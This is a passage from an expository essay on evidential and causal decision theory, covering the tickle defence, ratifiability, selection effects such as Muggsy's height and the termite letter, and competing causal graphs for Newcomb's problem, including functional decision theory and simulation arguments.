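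If all 1,000 people in the example had the same urge and the same beliefs, the kind of introspection Eells had in mind would reveal no difference between the smokers and the abstainers. The decision maker's credences would stay at 33.4% and 9.4%, and EDT would recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should smoke anyway. He asks his readers to imagine noticing that people who seem to decide rationally get cancer more often than people who don't, and asks whether they would then try to avoid cancer by acting in a way they considered irrational.

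An evidentialist might accept that she should abstain here. Neal would then ask why she recommends smoking when the lesion affects desire. She could consistently answer that the act is evidence of the lesion in the first case but not in the second. But she would then be conceding that EDT and CDT conflict in a case with a hidden common cause, which the tickle defence was supposed to rule out.

One might instead extend the defence by adding her decision rule to what she knows about herself, but this makes smoking hard to evaluate. If she is certain that she follows EDT and that EDT tells her to abstain, then to evaluate smoking she has to suppose that she breaks her own rule, and she can't learn from the records what breaking it would be evidence of.

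### Ratifiability

Jeffrey proposed a second repair, which doesn't mention common causes. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best supposing the agent has decided on it. As Khan explains it, the agent should judge her acts by the news value she expects to assign to them once she has made her decision, rather than the value she assigns to them now. For this to make sense, deciding on an act and performing it must be different events, so that she can suppose she has decided to abstain and ask what would happen if she smoked after all.

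Assume that the decision carries all the news about the lesion, and that going back on it would carry none. Then the sums are:

| Supposed decision | Cancer, whichever act follows | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 33.4% | −23.4 | −33.4 |
| To abstain | 9.4% | +0.6 | −9.4 |

Smoking looks better to her whether she has decided to smoke or to abstain, so it is the only ratifiable act. She can work this out without knowing anything about urges.

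The assumption that going back on a decision provides no new evidence is a strong one. Someone who decides not to smoke and then finds herself smoking may well have learned something about whether she has the lesion. Bas van Fraassen made the point with the two prisoners who think alike. Suppose that either of them might slip and do the opposite of what he has chosen, and that their tendencies to slip are correlated. Even if each prisoner's decision gives him no new evidence about the other, his *act* still does, and EDT again recommends cooperating.

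The same example is a problem for the tickle defence, because slips don't pass through beliefs and desires. According to Armendt, the defence therefore works only if the agent believes that her slips are balanced in a particular way. Eells and Sober replied that someone who expects her act to match the outcome however she deliberates shouldn't think that standards of rational decision apply to her problem. The less they apply, the less it matters if EDT gives bad advice. Armendt accepts this for the extreme case in which deliberation makes no difference. But correlated slips can be rare, and then the prisoner has a real choice to make, which EDT still gets wrong by causal standards.

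*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a case in which both repairs fail. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't smoke. Knowing her urge doesn't help, because smoking would still prove that she had the lesion. Deciding to abstain is now ratifiable, since even after that decision, smoking would be terrible news.

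There is also some doubt about whether ratifiability is a good test at all. Armendt discusses a problem with three acts, due to Eells and William Harper, in which a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If she has decided on A, the forecast was almost certainly "not C", and B would give her more. If she has decided on C, A would give her more. But if she starts with a credence of 60% that the forecast was C, CDT's formula values A at 3.4, C at 3.2 and B at 2.4. Eells and Harper think she should still choose B. Armendt thinks she should choose A. He thinks it is nice when the best act is also one she would remain happy with, but that rationality doesn't require it.

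In other problems no available act is ratifiable. In a story Khan discusses, a woman meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting where people will be, and he has already written one of the two cities in his appointment book. If she decides to stay, she should expect him in Damascus and would rather flee, and if she decides to flee, she would rather stay.

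### Why the predictor is a harder case

Eells thought his defence also made EDT recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the chooser felt a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million was in the opaque box, she would learn nothing more about the money from her choice, so she would take both. Without such a tickle, she has to rely on her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, and the predictor may have used something else. As Neal points out, the problem fixes what the participants want and what they believe about the setup. If some of them take one box and others two, they must differ in their decision rules or in how well they apply them. This makes the problem more like the case where the lesion affects the decision rule than the case where it causes an urge.

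The payoffs in Newcomb's problem also make the requirement much stricter. In the smoking example, EDT agrees with CDT once the gap between the two conditional probabilities of cancer falls below 10 percentage points. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding gap would have to fall below 0.1 percentage points, because EDT favours one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. Self-knowledge that removed 99% of an 80-point gap would leave 0.8 points, and EDT would still take one box.

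The rest of the gap may disappear as the chooser deliberates. Eells and Jeffrey both expected the correlation to be gone by the time she reached a decision, but Brian Skyrms showed that she might never reach one. In his model, which Huttegger sets out, she becomes steadily more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected utility. The gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of what she will do, whichever act she chooses.

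Suppose the gap is 80 points when she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is her credence that she will take both. EDT then favours one box until p falls to about 0.03%. Below that, the gap is so small that two boxes look better and p rises again. So she stays at 0.03%, nearly certain that she will take one box but, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She would reach two-boxing only if she began more than 99.96% sure that she would take both.

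Eells responded with a model in which the chooser also feels some urgency to act, which moves her out of this state. Huttegger objects that a person's impatience is no part of EDT, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger instead lets the gap shrink as deliberation goes on, however sure the chooser is about what she will do. When the two acts have equal expected utility, she keeps examining her attitudes and the gap keeps shrinking, so taking both boxes comes to have the higher expected utility. She eventually becomes certain that she will take both.

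Huttegger's repair makes EDT and CDT agree, but mostly because he assumes that enough deliberation will remove the correlation. He accepts that it may not. If the chooser believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, something that influences her choice remains hidden from her, and her choice is still evidence about the money. The repair also fails for some other problems with a predictor. Khan shows that in the Damascus case, an evidential decision maker who deliberates in Huttegger's way can become certain that she should stay or that she should flee, depending on her starting credences, and both conclusions are faulty by CDT's standards.

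## What if the correlation comes from selection?

In the cases so far, some chain of causes connected the act to the outcome, even when the decision maker didn't know about it. But selection can correlate two things even when neither causes the other and they have no common cause, as in the register that listed only people who eat bananas or get migraines.

Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, gives the example of Fiona, who eats lunch at one restaurant and dinner at another with a different supplier. Normally, learning that her lunch was safe would give her no evidence about her dinner. But if she has food poisoning the next day and then learns that her lunch was safe, she should suspect her dinner. Food poisoning is a collider, a common effect of two variables. The causal Markov condition implies that the safety of the two meals is independent as long as Fiona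 knows nothing about the collider or its effects, but it allows a correlation once she knows she is ill.

### Muggsy's height

Stern turns this pattern into a Newcomb problem, which he believes is the first of its kind. On Muggsy's planet, one gene makes people short and disposes them to smoke. Another makes people short and disposes them to get cancer. Smoking doesn't cause cancer. Muggsy knows that he is short, but not which gene he has. He would find smoking unpleasant, and he would hate to get cancer. The graph is

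smoking ← smoking gene → short ← cancer gene → cancer.

Suppose the smoking gene and the cancer gene each occur independently in 10% of people, and people are short exactly when they have at least one of the two. A short person without the smoking gene must have the cancer gene. A short person with the smoking gene has only a 10% chance of also having the cancer gene, because the smoking gene alone is enough to make them short.

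Let the other rates be the same as in the lesion example. Of people with the smoking gene, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of the rest. Of people with the cancer gene, 50% get cancer, compared with 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 people, 1,900 are short:

| Short people | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Abstainers | Abstainers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gene only (900) | 720 | 36 | 180 | 9 |
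| Cancer gene only (900) | 180 | 90 | 720 | 360 |
| Both genes (100) | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| All (1,900) | 980 | 166 | 920 | 379 |

So 16.9% of short smokers get cancer, compared with 41.2% of short abstainers. If smoking lowers Muggsy's utility by 10 and cancer lowers it by 100, EDT values smoking at −10 − 16.9 = −26.9 and abstaining at −41.2. EDT therefore recommends that he take up smoking, which he dislikes, because smoking would be a sign that the harmless gene made him short.

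CDT cuts the arrow from the smoking gene to smoking. Muggsy therefore learns nothing from his choice about why he is short, and his credence in cancer is 28.7% whether or not he smokes. The expected utility of smoking is −38.7 and that of abstaining is −28.7, so he abstains.

The two theories would agree if Muggsy didn't know his height, because in the whole population 9.5% of smokers and 9.5% of abstainers get cancer. They would also agree if the tickle defence applied, that is, if the smoking gene worked only through a desire whose strength Muggsy knew.

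### A search for a missing cause

A hypothetical researcher has studied only short people, and her causal model has no variable for height. She sees that smokers get much less cancer than abstainers. Because her model leaves out the selection, she might conclude that smoking protects people, or that a hidden trait makes them both smoke and resist cancer. She could spend years looking for this trait, which doesn't exist.

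If Muggsy adopts the model in which smoking protects people, CDT recommends smoking, and he will lose 10 units of utility. If he believes in the hidden trait, CDT recommends abstaining, which is the right choice, though his model is wrong. Data on tall people would reveal the mistake, since the correlation disappears when people of all heights are included.

Adjusting for height creates a false correlation between smoking and cancer, whereas adjusting for the lesion removed one. Applying the adjustment formula to short and tall people separately gives a cancer risk of 7.3% for smoking and 11.9% for abstaining, but the true risk is 9.5% for both. Height can look like a reasonable variable to adjust for because people usually reach their adult height before they have smoked for long.

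Real data can have this structure. Stern mentions that among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked are less likely to die than those whose mothers didn't. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and some of the other causes are more dangerous. A small baby whose mother smoked is less likely to have one of these more dangerous conditions, so smoking can look protective among small babies even though it isn't.

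### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which someone selects the evidence on purpose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a version in which a homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has a termite infestation that would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a letter asking for it. The predictor sends the letter, which also explains this procedure, only if she has termites or would pay, but not both. The predictor never errs, and the homeowner has received the letter.

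The problem is usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two". In *termite dilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail, since the predictor didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to.

Suppose that the chance of termites is 1%. A homeowner's average loss then depends on how she would respond to the letter:

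| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; pays $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

Termites cost both kinds of homeowner $10,000 on average. The other $990 is what the predictor extracts from the ones who pay.

The letter is a collider:

termites → letter ← prediction ← disposition → payment

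Before the letter arrives, a homeowner's disposition to pay is no evidence about termites. Among recipients, however, everyone who pays has a termite-free house and everyone who refuses has termites. EDT therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and recommends paying. CDT uses the same credence in termites for both acts, so it recommends refusing, which saves the homeowner $1,000.

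The original version, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), has higher stakes. A stock-trading AI assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender asks for $100 million. An agent disposed to refuse loses $0.6 million on average, while one disposed to pay loses $100.2 million.

### What can evidentialists say?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that Eells's defence doesn't apply to this problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratifiability doesn't help either. Both fail here for the same reason they fail in the case of the all-knowing predictor and the lesion. The predictor is infallible, so refusing to pay would prove that the homeowner has termites, whatever she knows about herself or has already decided. The one exception is a homeowner who is already certain that she won't pay, because EDT then has no credence conditional on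 paying and so can't evaluate that option.

An evidentialist could reply that this argument needs the predictor to be infallible. If the predictor sometimes errs, and the homeowner knows everything its prediction was based on, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends refusing. But she would have to know a great deal, and without that knowledge, paying looks worthwhile under EDT even when the predictor is right only 51.3% of the time about payers and refusers alike.

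She could also question what the averages prove. They compare dispositions before anyone receives a letter, and at that stage EDT would also recommend committing to refuse, if she could do so before the predictor studied her. Once the letter has arrived, she has to decide whether to pay, and recipients who paid are much better off than those who refused. A causal decision theorist will answer that the refusers already had termites when the letter came, which seems right. But he can't also rest his case on average losses, because one-boxers do better on average than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. The comparison is more useful to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory evaluates the output of a decision procedure instead of a single act. It recommends both taking one box and refusing to pay.

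David Lewis complained that EDT recommends "managing the news", like an ostrich with its head in the sand. According to *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024), Ahmed would reserve that comparison for a theory that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't do that. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think the letter supports Lewis's complaint anyway. They also offer another case that doesn't require a predictor.

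John's captors have flipped a fair coin, and if it landed tails they will torture him. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later round will also show red. The captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he sees red now.

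If John doesn't pay, his credence that he will be tortured is 90%. If he pays, the two lights are either both red, which leaves it at 90%, or green and red, which cancel out and leave it at 50%. He can't tell which, so his credence falls somewhere in between. EDT therefore recommends paying, though paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the argument depends on how John should update when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one view in that debate, paying wouldn't lower his credence at all, and EDT would recommend keeping the dollar.

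### Evidence about the outcome of one's own choice

Muggsy's choice doesn't affect his height, and the homeowner's choice doesn't affect whether she received the letter. In each case the collider is not an effect of the act, so the usual calculation with do(a) gives the causal answer. Stern's more troublesome cases, which he calls "exotic" choices, are those where the decision maker already has evidence about something her act helps to cause.

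One of them, which he owes to Nevin Climenhaga, involves a burglar who will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight, break down the door if it is still standing, and steal what he can. An infallible crystal ball shows a homeowner that her door will be down tomorrow morning. She could kick it down herself, which would hurt her foot a little and wouldn't deter the burglar. The graph is

kick → door down ← burglary.

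Assume that nothing else could bring the door down, that her kick would certainly work, and that a burglary costs her 1,000 and a kick costs her 1. She might intervene on the kick and then condition on what the crystal ball showed her:

- P(burglary | do(kick), door down) = 0.1%
- P(burglary | do(no kick), door down) = 100%

Kicking then has a value of −2 and not kicking a value of −1,000, so she kicks down her own door, even though she has no influence over which house the burglar picks. Intervening on the kick doesn't remove this correlation, because an intervention cuts only the arrows into the act, and the correlation arises through an effect of the act, along the arrow from the kick to the door.

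The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed this order of calculation, intervening first and conditioning afterwards, and Stern thinks it handles some cases well. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone that her lungs will blacken. Given that news, smoking is no further evidence of cancer, so the calculation favors smoking if she enjoys it. But suppose there is also a gene that blackens the lungs and protects against cancer. Abstaining is then evidence that she has the gene, so the calculation gives her a reason to abstain that has nothing to do with what smoking causes.

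Stern's solution is to treat the evidence as an intervention too. Instead of conditioning on "door down", the homeowner uses do(door down), which cuts the arrows into the door from both the kick and the burglary. The chance of a burglary is then 0.1% whether or not she kicks. Kicking comes to −2 and leaving the door alone to −1, so she doesn't kick.

This comes at a considerable price. The homeowner has learned that her door will be down, not that it will be down for reasons unconnected with her and the burglar. To use do(door down), she has to give up the ordinary rule of conditioning on exactly what she has learned, and Stern concedes that this might be the beginning of a new argument against CDT. He doesn't ask her to *believe* that the reasons are unconnected. He asks her to deliberate as if they were, and he justifies this with an idea from Frank Ramsey, that a person deciding what to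 do must treat her choice as irrelevant to whatever she regards as settled. (Whether even the act itself should count as an intervention is a separate dispute.)

The rule also leaves some cases open. If the oracle reveals only that the smoker's lungs will blacken moderately or severely, several interventions fit this information, and the rule doesn't select one.

Stern thinks the method has everyday uses. Suppose a patient reads a study whose variables are smoking, the gene, blackened lungs and cancer, and a test shows that her lungs are already black. The study's model has no variable for the present state of her lungs, so she enters the result under their future state, which smoking influences in the model. Conditioning on the result would give her the same spurious reason to abstain, and treating it as an intervention avoids this. But the intervention also cuts the arrow from the gene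 to blackened lungs, so she ignores what her black lungs suggest about whether she has the gene. Stern acknowledges that losing such a dependence could lead to bad advice if it bears on what her act will cause.

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow (2022) argues that causal decision theorists don't need Stern's rule. On his account, orthodox CDT first conditions on all the evidence and then considers the effects of each act. The order matters here, though not in ordinary choices. After seeing the fallen door, the homeowner has some credence that the burglar will come. Kicking the door would not change whether he comes, so by this calculation it would only hurt her foot.

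Gallow also objects to the advice Stern's rule gives. Suppose someone can take either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. Stern's rule requires her to hold this fixed, so that she will be $100 richer whichever she takes, and the rule therefore permits her to take the $1. Gallow thinks she should take the $100. Her knowledge that she will be $100 richer depends on her taking the $100, so she shouldn't assume she will be $100 richer when she evaluates taking the $1.

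Gallow has a similar complaint about the smoker. If almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs, she doesn't know that hers will blacken *whatever she does*. A friend who watched her smoke and die of cancer would say that her choice had killed her. So he thinks she should abstain and, if she does, suspect that the oracle was wrong.

Orthodox CDT has its own difficulty when someone foresees that her lungs will be blackened and the cause could be either smoking or a rare gene. If she expects to smoke, smoking will probably be the cause, so according to CDT she should abstain. If she expects to abstain, she probably has the gene, so according to CDT she may as well smoke. Gallow regards this instability as a defect, but argues that foreknowledge doesn't create it, since CDT is also unstable in Death in Damascus.

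## Which causal graph fits Newcomb's problem?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem is almost always right, but the story leaves out how. This hardly matters for EDT, as long as the chooser has no reason to think she is an exception. A causal decision maker needs to know what connects her choice to the prediction, and there are four main candidates.

Suppose that of 1,000 earlier choosers, 500 took one box and 500 took both, and the predictor was right about 495 people in each group. All four graphs below can reproduce these figures. Where a graph includes a variable that causes the choice, people always choose in line with it, and the prediction matches it 99% of the time.

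| Graph | What the chooser sets | CDT's value: one box | CDT's value: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| choice ← predisposition → prediction | Her choice | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| choice → prediction | Her choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| choice ← decision → prediction | Her decision | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| choice ← output of a procedure → prediction | The procedure's output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

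Under the predisposition graph, the chooser's credence in a full box stays at 50% for both acts, so CDT recommends both boxes. Under the other graphs, whatever she sets influences the prediction, and CDT's sums are the same as EDT's. Three of the graphs have the same shape. They differ in what the middle variable stands for and in whether the chooser gets to set it. (Whether choosing amounts to setting a variable at all is a further question.)

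### A common cause or an arrow into the past?

The predisposition graph fits the order of events. The choice comes too late to cause the prediction, and the chooser never sees the prediction, so it doesn't cause her choice either. A common cause is the obvious explanation for the correlation, assuming nobody has removed the predictor's failures from the record. But nobody knows what the predisposition is. It would have to indicate, 99 times in 100, what a person will conclude, however long and hard she thinks.

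An arrow from the choice to the prediction would account for the predictor's record without any hidden variable. Ordinary speech gives this arrow some support, because "if you took one box, you would get a million" can be read as true when the predictor is very reliable. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, credits this observation to Terry Horgan. But the referee thinks another reading is more natural, on which you would get an empty box if you took one that was already empty.

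A causal arrow from the choice to the prediction would contradict the story, since Nozick explicitly excluded influence backwards in time. MacDermott and colleagues draw this arrow in one of their graphs, but only to represent a correlation. A decision maker who mistook it for a causal arrow would wrongly calculate that intervening on the choice changes the prediction.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that both the paradox and their solution to it stay the same if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice. This is plausible as long as the choice doesn't influence the prediction. If the predictor wrote down a guess in a sealed room the next day, with no news of the choice, two-boxers could argue just as they do now.

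### Does the story leave the probabilities open?

Wolpert and Benford's solution is that the arguments for taking one box and for taking two assume different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a graph whose arrows organise a probability distribution but need not represent causes. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two nets are incompatible, and conclude that the conflict arises only when people are sloppy about which net they have in mind. The 2009 version of *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* proposes stating the whole game with a single graph, as conventional game theory does.

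Neal replies that only one of their two readings describes Newcomb's problem. On that reading, the predictor is accurate whichever choice people make. On the other, the prediction is probabilistically independent of the choice, so the predictor has no skill. If a chooser believed that, her credence that the opaque box is full would be the same for both acts, and EDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes.

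I think Neal is right about this. The argument for taking both boxes needs only causal independence. The predisposition graph fits the 99% record and still supports taking both boxes. But the record leaves the causal structure open, just as Cheryl's record of bananas and migraines did.

### A decision that came first

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until he became dissatisfied with the usual explanation for why two-boxers leave with only $1,000, which is that the predictor rewards irrational people. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), he argues that causal decision theorists should take one box. His argument depends on distinguishing an act from the decision that causes it.

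He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, you get the money whatever you do the next day. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it seems you can't form the intention.

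Spohn thinks you can, if you make the decision before midnight and it includes a refusal to reconsider. The graph is then

drinking ← decision → scanner's reading.

Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few hours of sickness, and deciding not to drink brings neither. So you should decide to drink, and at noon you drink without reconsidering.

Spohn gives Newcomb's problem the same structure. The chooser's decision state, by which he means the beliefs and desires that lead to her intention, causes both her choice and the prediction. Omitting the decision state from the graph leaves an arrow from the choice to the prediction, which Spohn calls a "shadow arrow". This arrow represents the omitted common cause, so it can support one-boxing without the choice influencing the past.

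Eells had also put the decision state in his graph, but he connected it differently. Some earlier factor X influences the prediction directly, and it influences the choice only through the decision state:

choice ← decision ← X → prediction.

Setting the decision now does not change the prediction. With the figures from the table, CDT values one box at $500,000 and both boxes at $501,000, even if she sets her decision and not just her choice. The disagreement between Eells and Spohn therefore depends on whether the predictor responded to the decision itself or to something that preceded it.

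Spohn illustrates the difference with two smoking cases. He agrees that in the usual lesion story, someone who wants to smoke should smoke. In his variant, the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He says a rational person should then not have the desire, and so should not smoke. This is good advice for someone who can still influence what she will want. But someone who has the desire has already suffered its effects, so she would give up a pleasure for nothing by abstaining.

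Newcomb's chooser has a similar problem, since she may hear about the boxes only once she is standing in front of them. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, and that her deliberation merely uncovers this. He notes that people have a settled view about whether there are polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. He concedes that this may be a weak point in his account, but insists that it is the only one. According to Neal, Spohn's answer conflicts with the common-sense idea that people can reconsider a view and come to a different conclusion.

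Spohn's own change of mind is a fairly good example of what Neal means. Spohn could reply that the predictor needs only his commitment on the day, and that most people's commitments may well be stable over a single hour of deliberation. But then his graph fits only some choosers. It doesn't fit someone who enters the room undecided and decides at the boxes, because her decision state forms too late to influence the prediction.

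### Two copies of one program

Soares and Fallenstein use a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents to show what they think an ordinary causal graph leaves out. Each agent knows that the other is identical to it, and they can't communicate. The payoffs to the first agent are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

In their causal graph, an arrow leads from each agent's action to the first agent's payoff, and nothing connects the actions. If *p* is the probability that the other agent cooperates, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. CDT recommends defecting for every value of *p*, so both agents defect and get 1 each.

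These sums include cases in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. Topper (2020) explains in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that such cases can't occur, because a deterministic procedure gives the same output for the same problem wherever and whenever it runs. Randomising doesn't change this. If both agents decide to flip a coin, the coins may land differently, but both made the same decision.

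MacDermott and colleagues improve the graph by adding the source code as a common cause of both agents' actions. The graph then represents the correlation correctly, but CDT still recommends defecting, because setting one agent's action cuts its link to the code and leaves the other agent's action unchanged.

Soares and Fallenstein instead add a variable for the output of the procedure that both agents run:

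first agent's action ← output → second agent's action.

Setting the output changes both actions together, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1, and each agent cooperates. Functional decision theory chooses this way. A causal decision theorist can answer that if a hardware fault changed one machine's action, the other machine's action would stay the same. That is true, and Soares and Fallenstein don't dispute it, but they deny that a fault in one machine is the right thing to imagine when an agent asks what would happen if it chose differently.

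MacDermott and colleagues make this difference precise. A causal model must specify what it means to intervene on each variable. For example, an intervention could change what the source code compiles into on one machine or on every machine. They call a model with the second kind of intervention "logical-causal", because the intervention is on something abstract rather than a particular piece of hardware.

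Their "mechanised" graphs give every ordinary variable an extra parent, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The extra parent of the choice is the chooser's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow leads from the decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction, because the predictor's behaviour depends on the rule. A version of CDT that sets the rule instead of the choice therefore takes one box, using only ordinary physical causation. The same version defects against its twin, because changing the rule in one machine has no physical effect on the other. Cooperation between the twins requires the logical notion of causation as well as setting the rule.

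### Can anyone draw the richer graph?

Soares and Fallenstein said in 2014 that they had no general method for building a graph with logical connections. Whoever builds the graph would have to recognise the agent's procedure wherever it runs, including in a program written in another language or deliberately obscured. The agent also needs to know how strongly its output is connected with every other procedure that matters, including ones that use only a rough model of it. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph includes this dependence, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent should cooperate. If the opponent matched it less than 75% of the time, it should defect.

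They also tried doing without a graph. In this version, the agent searches for mathematical proofs that if its procedure outputs a certain policy, a certain outcome follows, and it adopts the policy with the best provable outcome. The method fails for very simple procedures. If a program always outputs "low", it provably doesn't output "medium". Anything then follows from the false assumption that it does, including that "medium" leads to the best possible outcome.

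The referee in *On Functional Decision Theory* regards this as a problem for the theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has a different output from its actual one, and the referee knows of no good account of how to suppose something mathematically impossible. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses one box, which could easily have been true.

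He also describes a case in which the shared procedure has strange consequences. Someone is sure that having children would make her life miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, she probably wouldn't exist, and she would much rather have a miserable life than not exist. So under functional decision theory, she should have children.

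In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues wrote that no one could yet say how an agent might learn the effects of logical interventions from observation and experiment, "even in principle". No general method seems to have appeared since. MacDermott and colleagues suggest *conditioning* on the decision rule instead of intervening on it. This requires only correlations, and they think it leads to the same choices as functional decision theory except in problems like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined. But it avoids the need for the missing causal graph by returning to evidential reasoning.

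### Prediction from statistics

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because philosophers haven't asked how the predictor makes its predictions. He considers two methods and argues that CDT gives the right answer for each, though the two answers differ.

In the first, the predictor sorts people into categories, for example by education and blood pressure, and uses records of how often people in each category took one box. For this to be a Newcomb problem, the chooser must not know too much about her category. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty.

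He then imagines choosers from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in religion, diet, reading and ancestry, and any of these might influence how a person thinks about the boxes. The predictor might be using library records or bowling scores. A chooser can't hope to find out which of these factors connects her with the prediction, but she doesn't need to, because CDT recommends taking both boxes under every such hypothesis. The example also answers the complaint that nobody knows what the predisposition is, at least for a predictor of moderate accuracy, because the predisposition can be a mixture of many ordinary influences.

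To strengthen the case, Neal describes an impersonal version of the problem. The predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on what most of the population would do. The choosers know that either 80% or 20% of the population would take one box, and they initially consider the two equally likely. A chooser who considers herself typical should be 80% confident that her choice matches the majority's. EDT then values one box at $800,000 and both boxes at $201,000. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

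The usual taunt that one-boxers are rich and two-boxers aren't therefore fails within a population. An evidentialist could still point out that populations of one-boxers are richer than populations of two-boxers. Neal would answer that a single chooser can't turn one population into the other. That is true, but evidentialists don't accept this causal premise as decisive.

### Prediction by simulation

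Neal doubts that statistics could ever make a predictor right 99.99% of the time. A person's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. He thinks predicting such a choice would require simulating her thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible.

Suppose the predictor can simulate the chooser. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. The simulation is then conscious and has experiences just like the real chooser's, so someone deliberating about the boxes can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulation.

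If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. This is an arrow from a choice to the prediction, but it runs forwards in time. If she has equal credence in the two possibilities and wants the real chooser to have the money in either case, CDT prefers one box by

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

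The weakest step is the claim that she might be the simulation, but the argument works with any credence above 1 in 1,001. Someone who was 99% sure that functionalism is false, and who split the remaining 1% equally between being real and being simulated, would still take one box. To resist the argument, she has to be almost certain that she isn't a simulation, and she might have grounds for this if she thinks a simulation would have no experiences. Neal says that in that case she should treat the predictor like one that uses statistics, and take both boxes.

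She might also doubt that the predictor needed to simulate *her*. Someone who has defended two-boxing in print for thirty years may be easy to predict without a simulation, even if people who waver are not. Still, she would have to be very sure that the predictor didn't simulate her.

The assumption about what she wants is more vulnerable. In the standard problem, the chooser cares only about the money she receives, and a simulation receives nothing. A chooser who wouldn't care about the real chooser if she were the simulation has only the case where she is real to consider, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds this indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and she can never be sure which one she is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be either, CDT recommends one box as long as she would care about the real chooser's money more than about a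 thousandth as much as her own. I find this convincing as a description of most people, but it changes the preferences the original problem gave her. Neal allows that a chooser who is unsure whether she is real may not be facing a proper Newcomb problem, and that, if so, a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

The details of the simulation matter too. If the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice, a single simulated choice changes the prediction only when the other two disagree. A chooser who is certain that all her counterparts will take one box then has a causal reason to take both. Neal calculates that she does best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns the real chooser eight cents more on average than always taking one box.

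### Facts, and what counts as the decision

A complete record of how the predictor worked would end some of the disagreements in this debate. It would show whether the predictor used bowling scores or a simulation, and whether it responded to a decision the chooser had already made, as in Spohn's graph, or to something earlier, as in Eells's. Whether a simulation has experiences is a harder question, but it isn't about decision theory.

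The record wouldn't settle the dispute about the identical programs, because nothing about them is hidden. Both sides agree that the outputs will match and that tampering with one machine would not affect the other. They disagree about whether the agent is deciding what one machine does or what the procedure run by both machines outputs.

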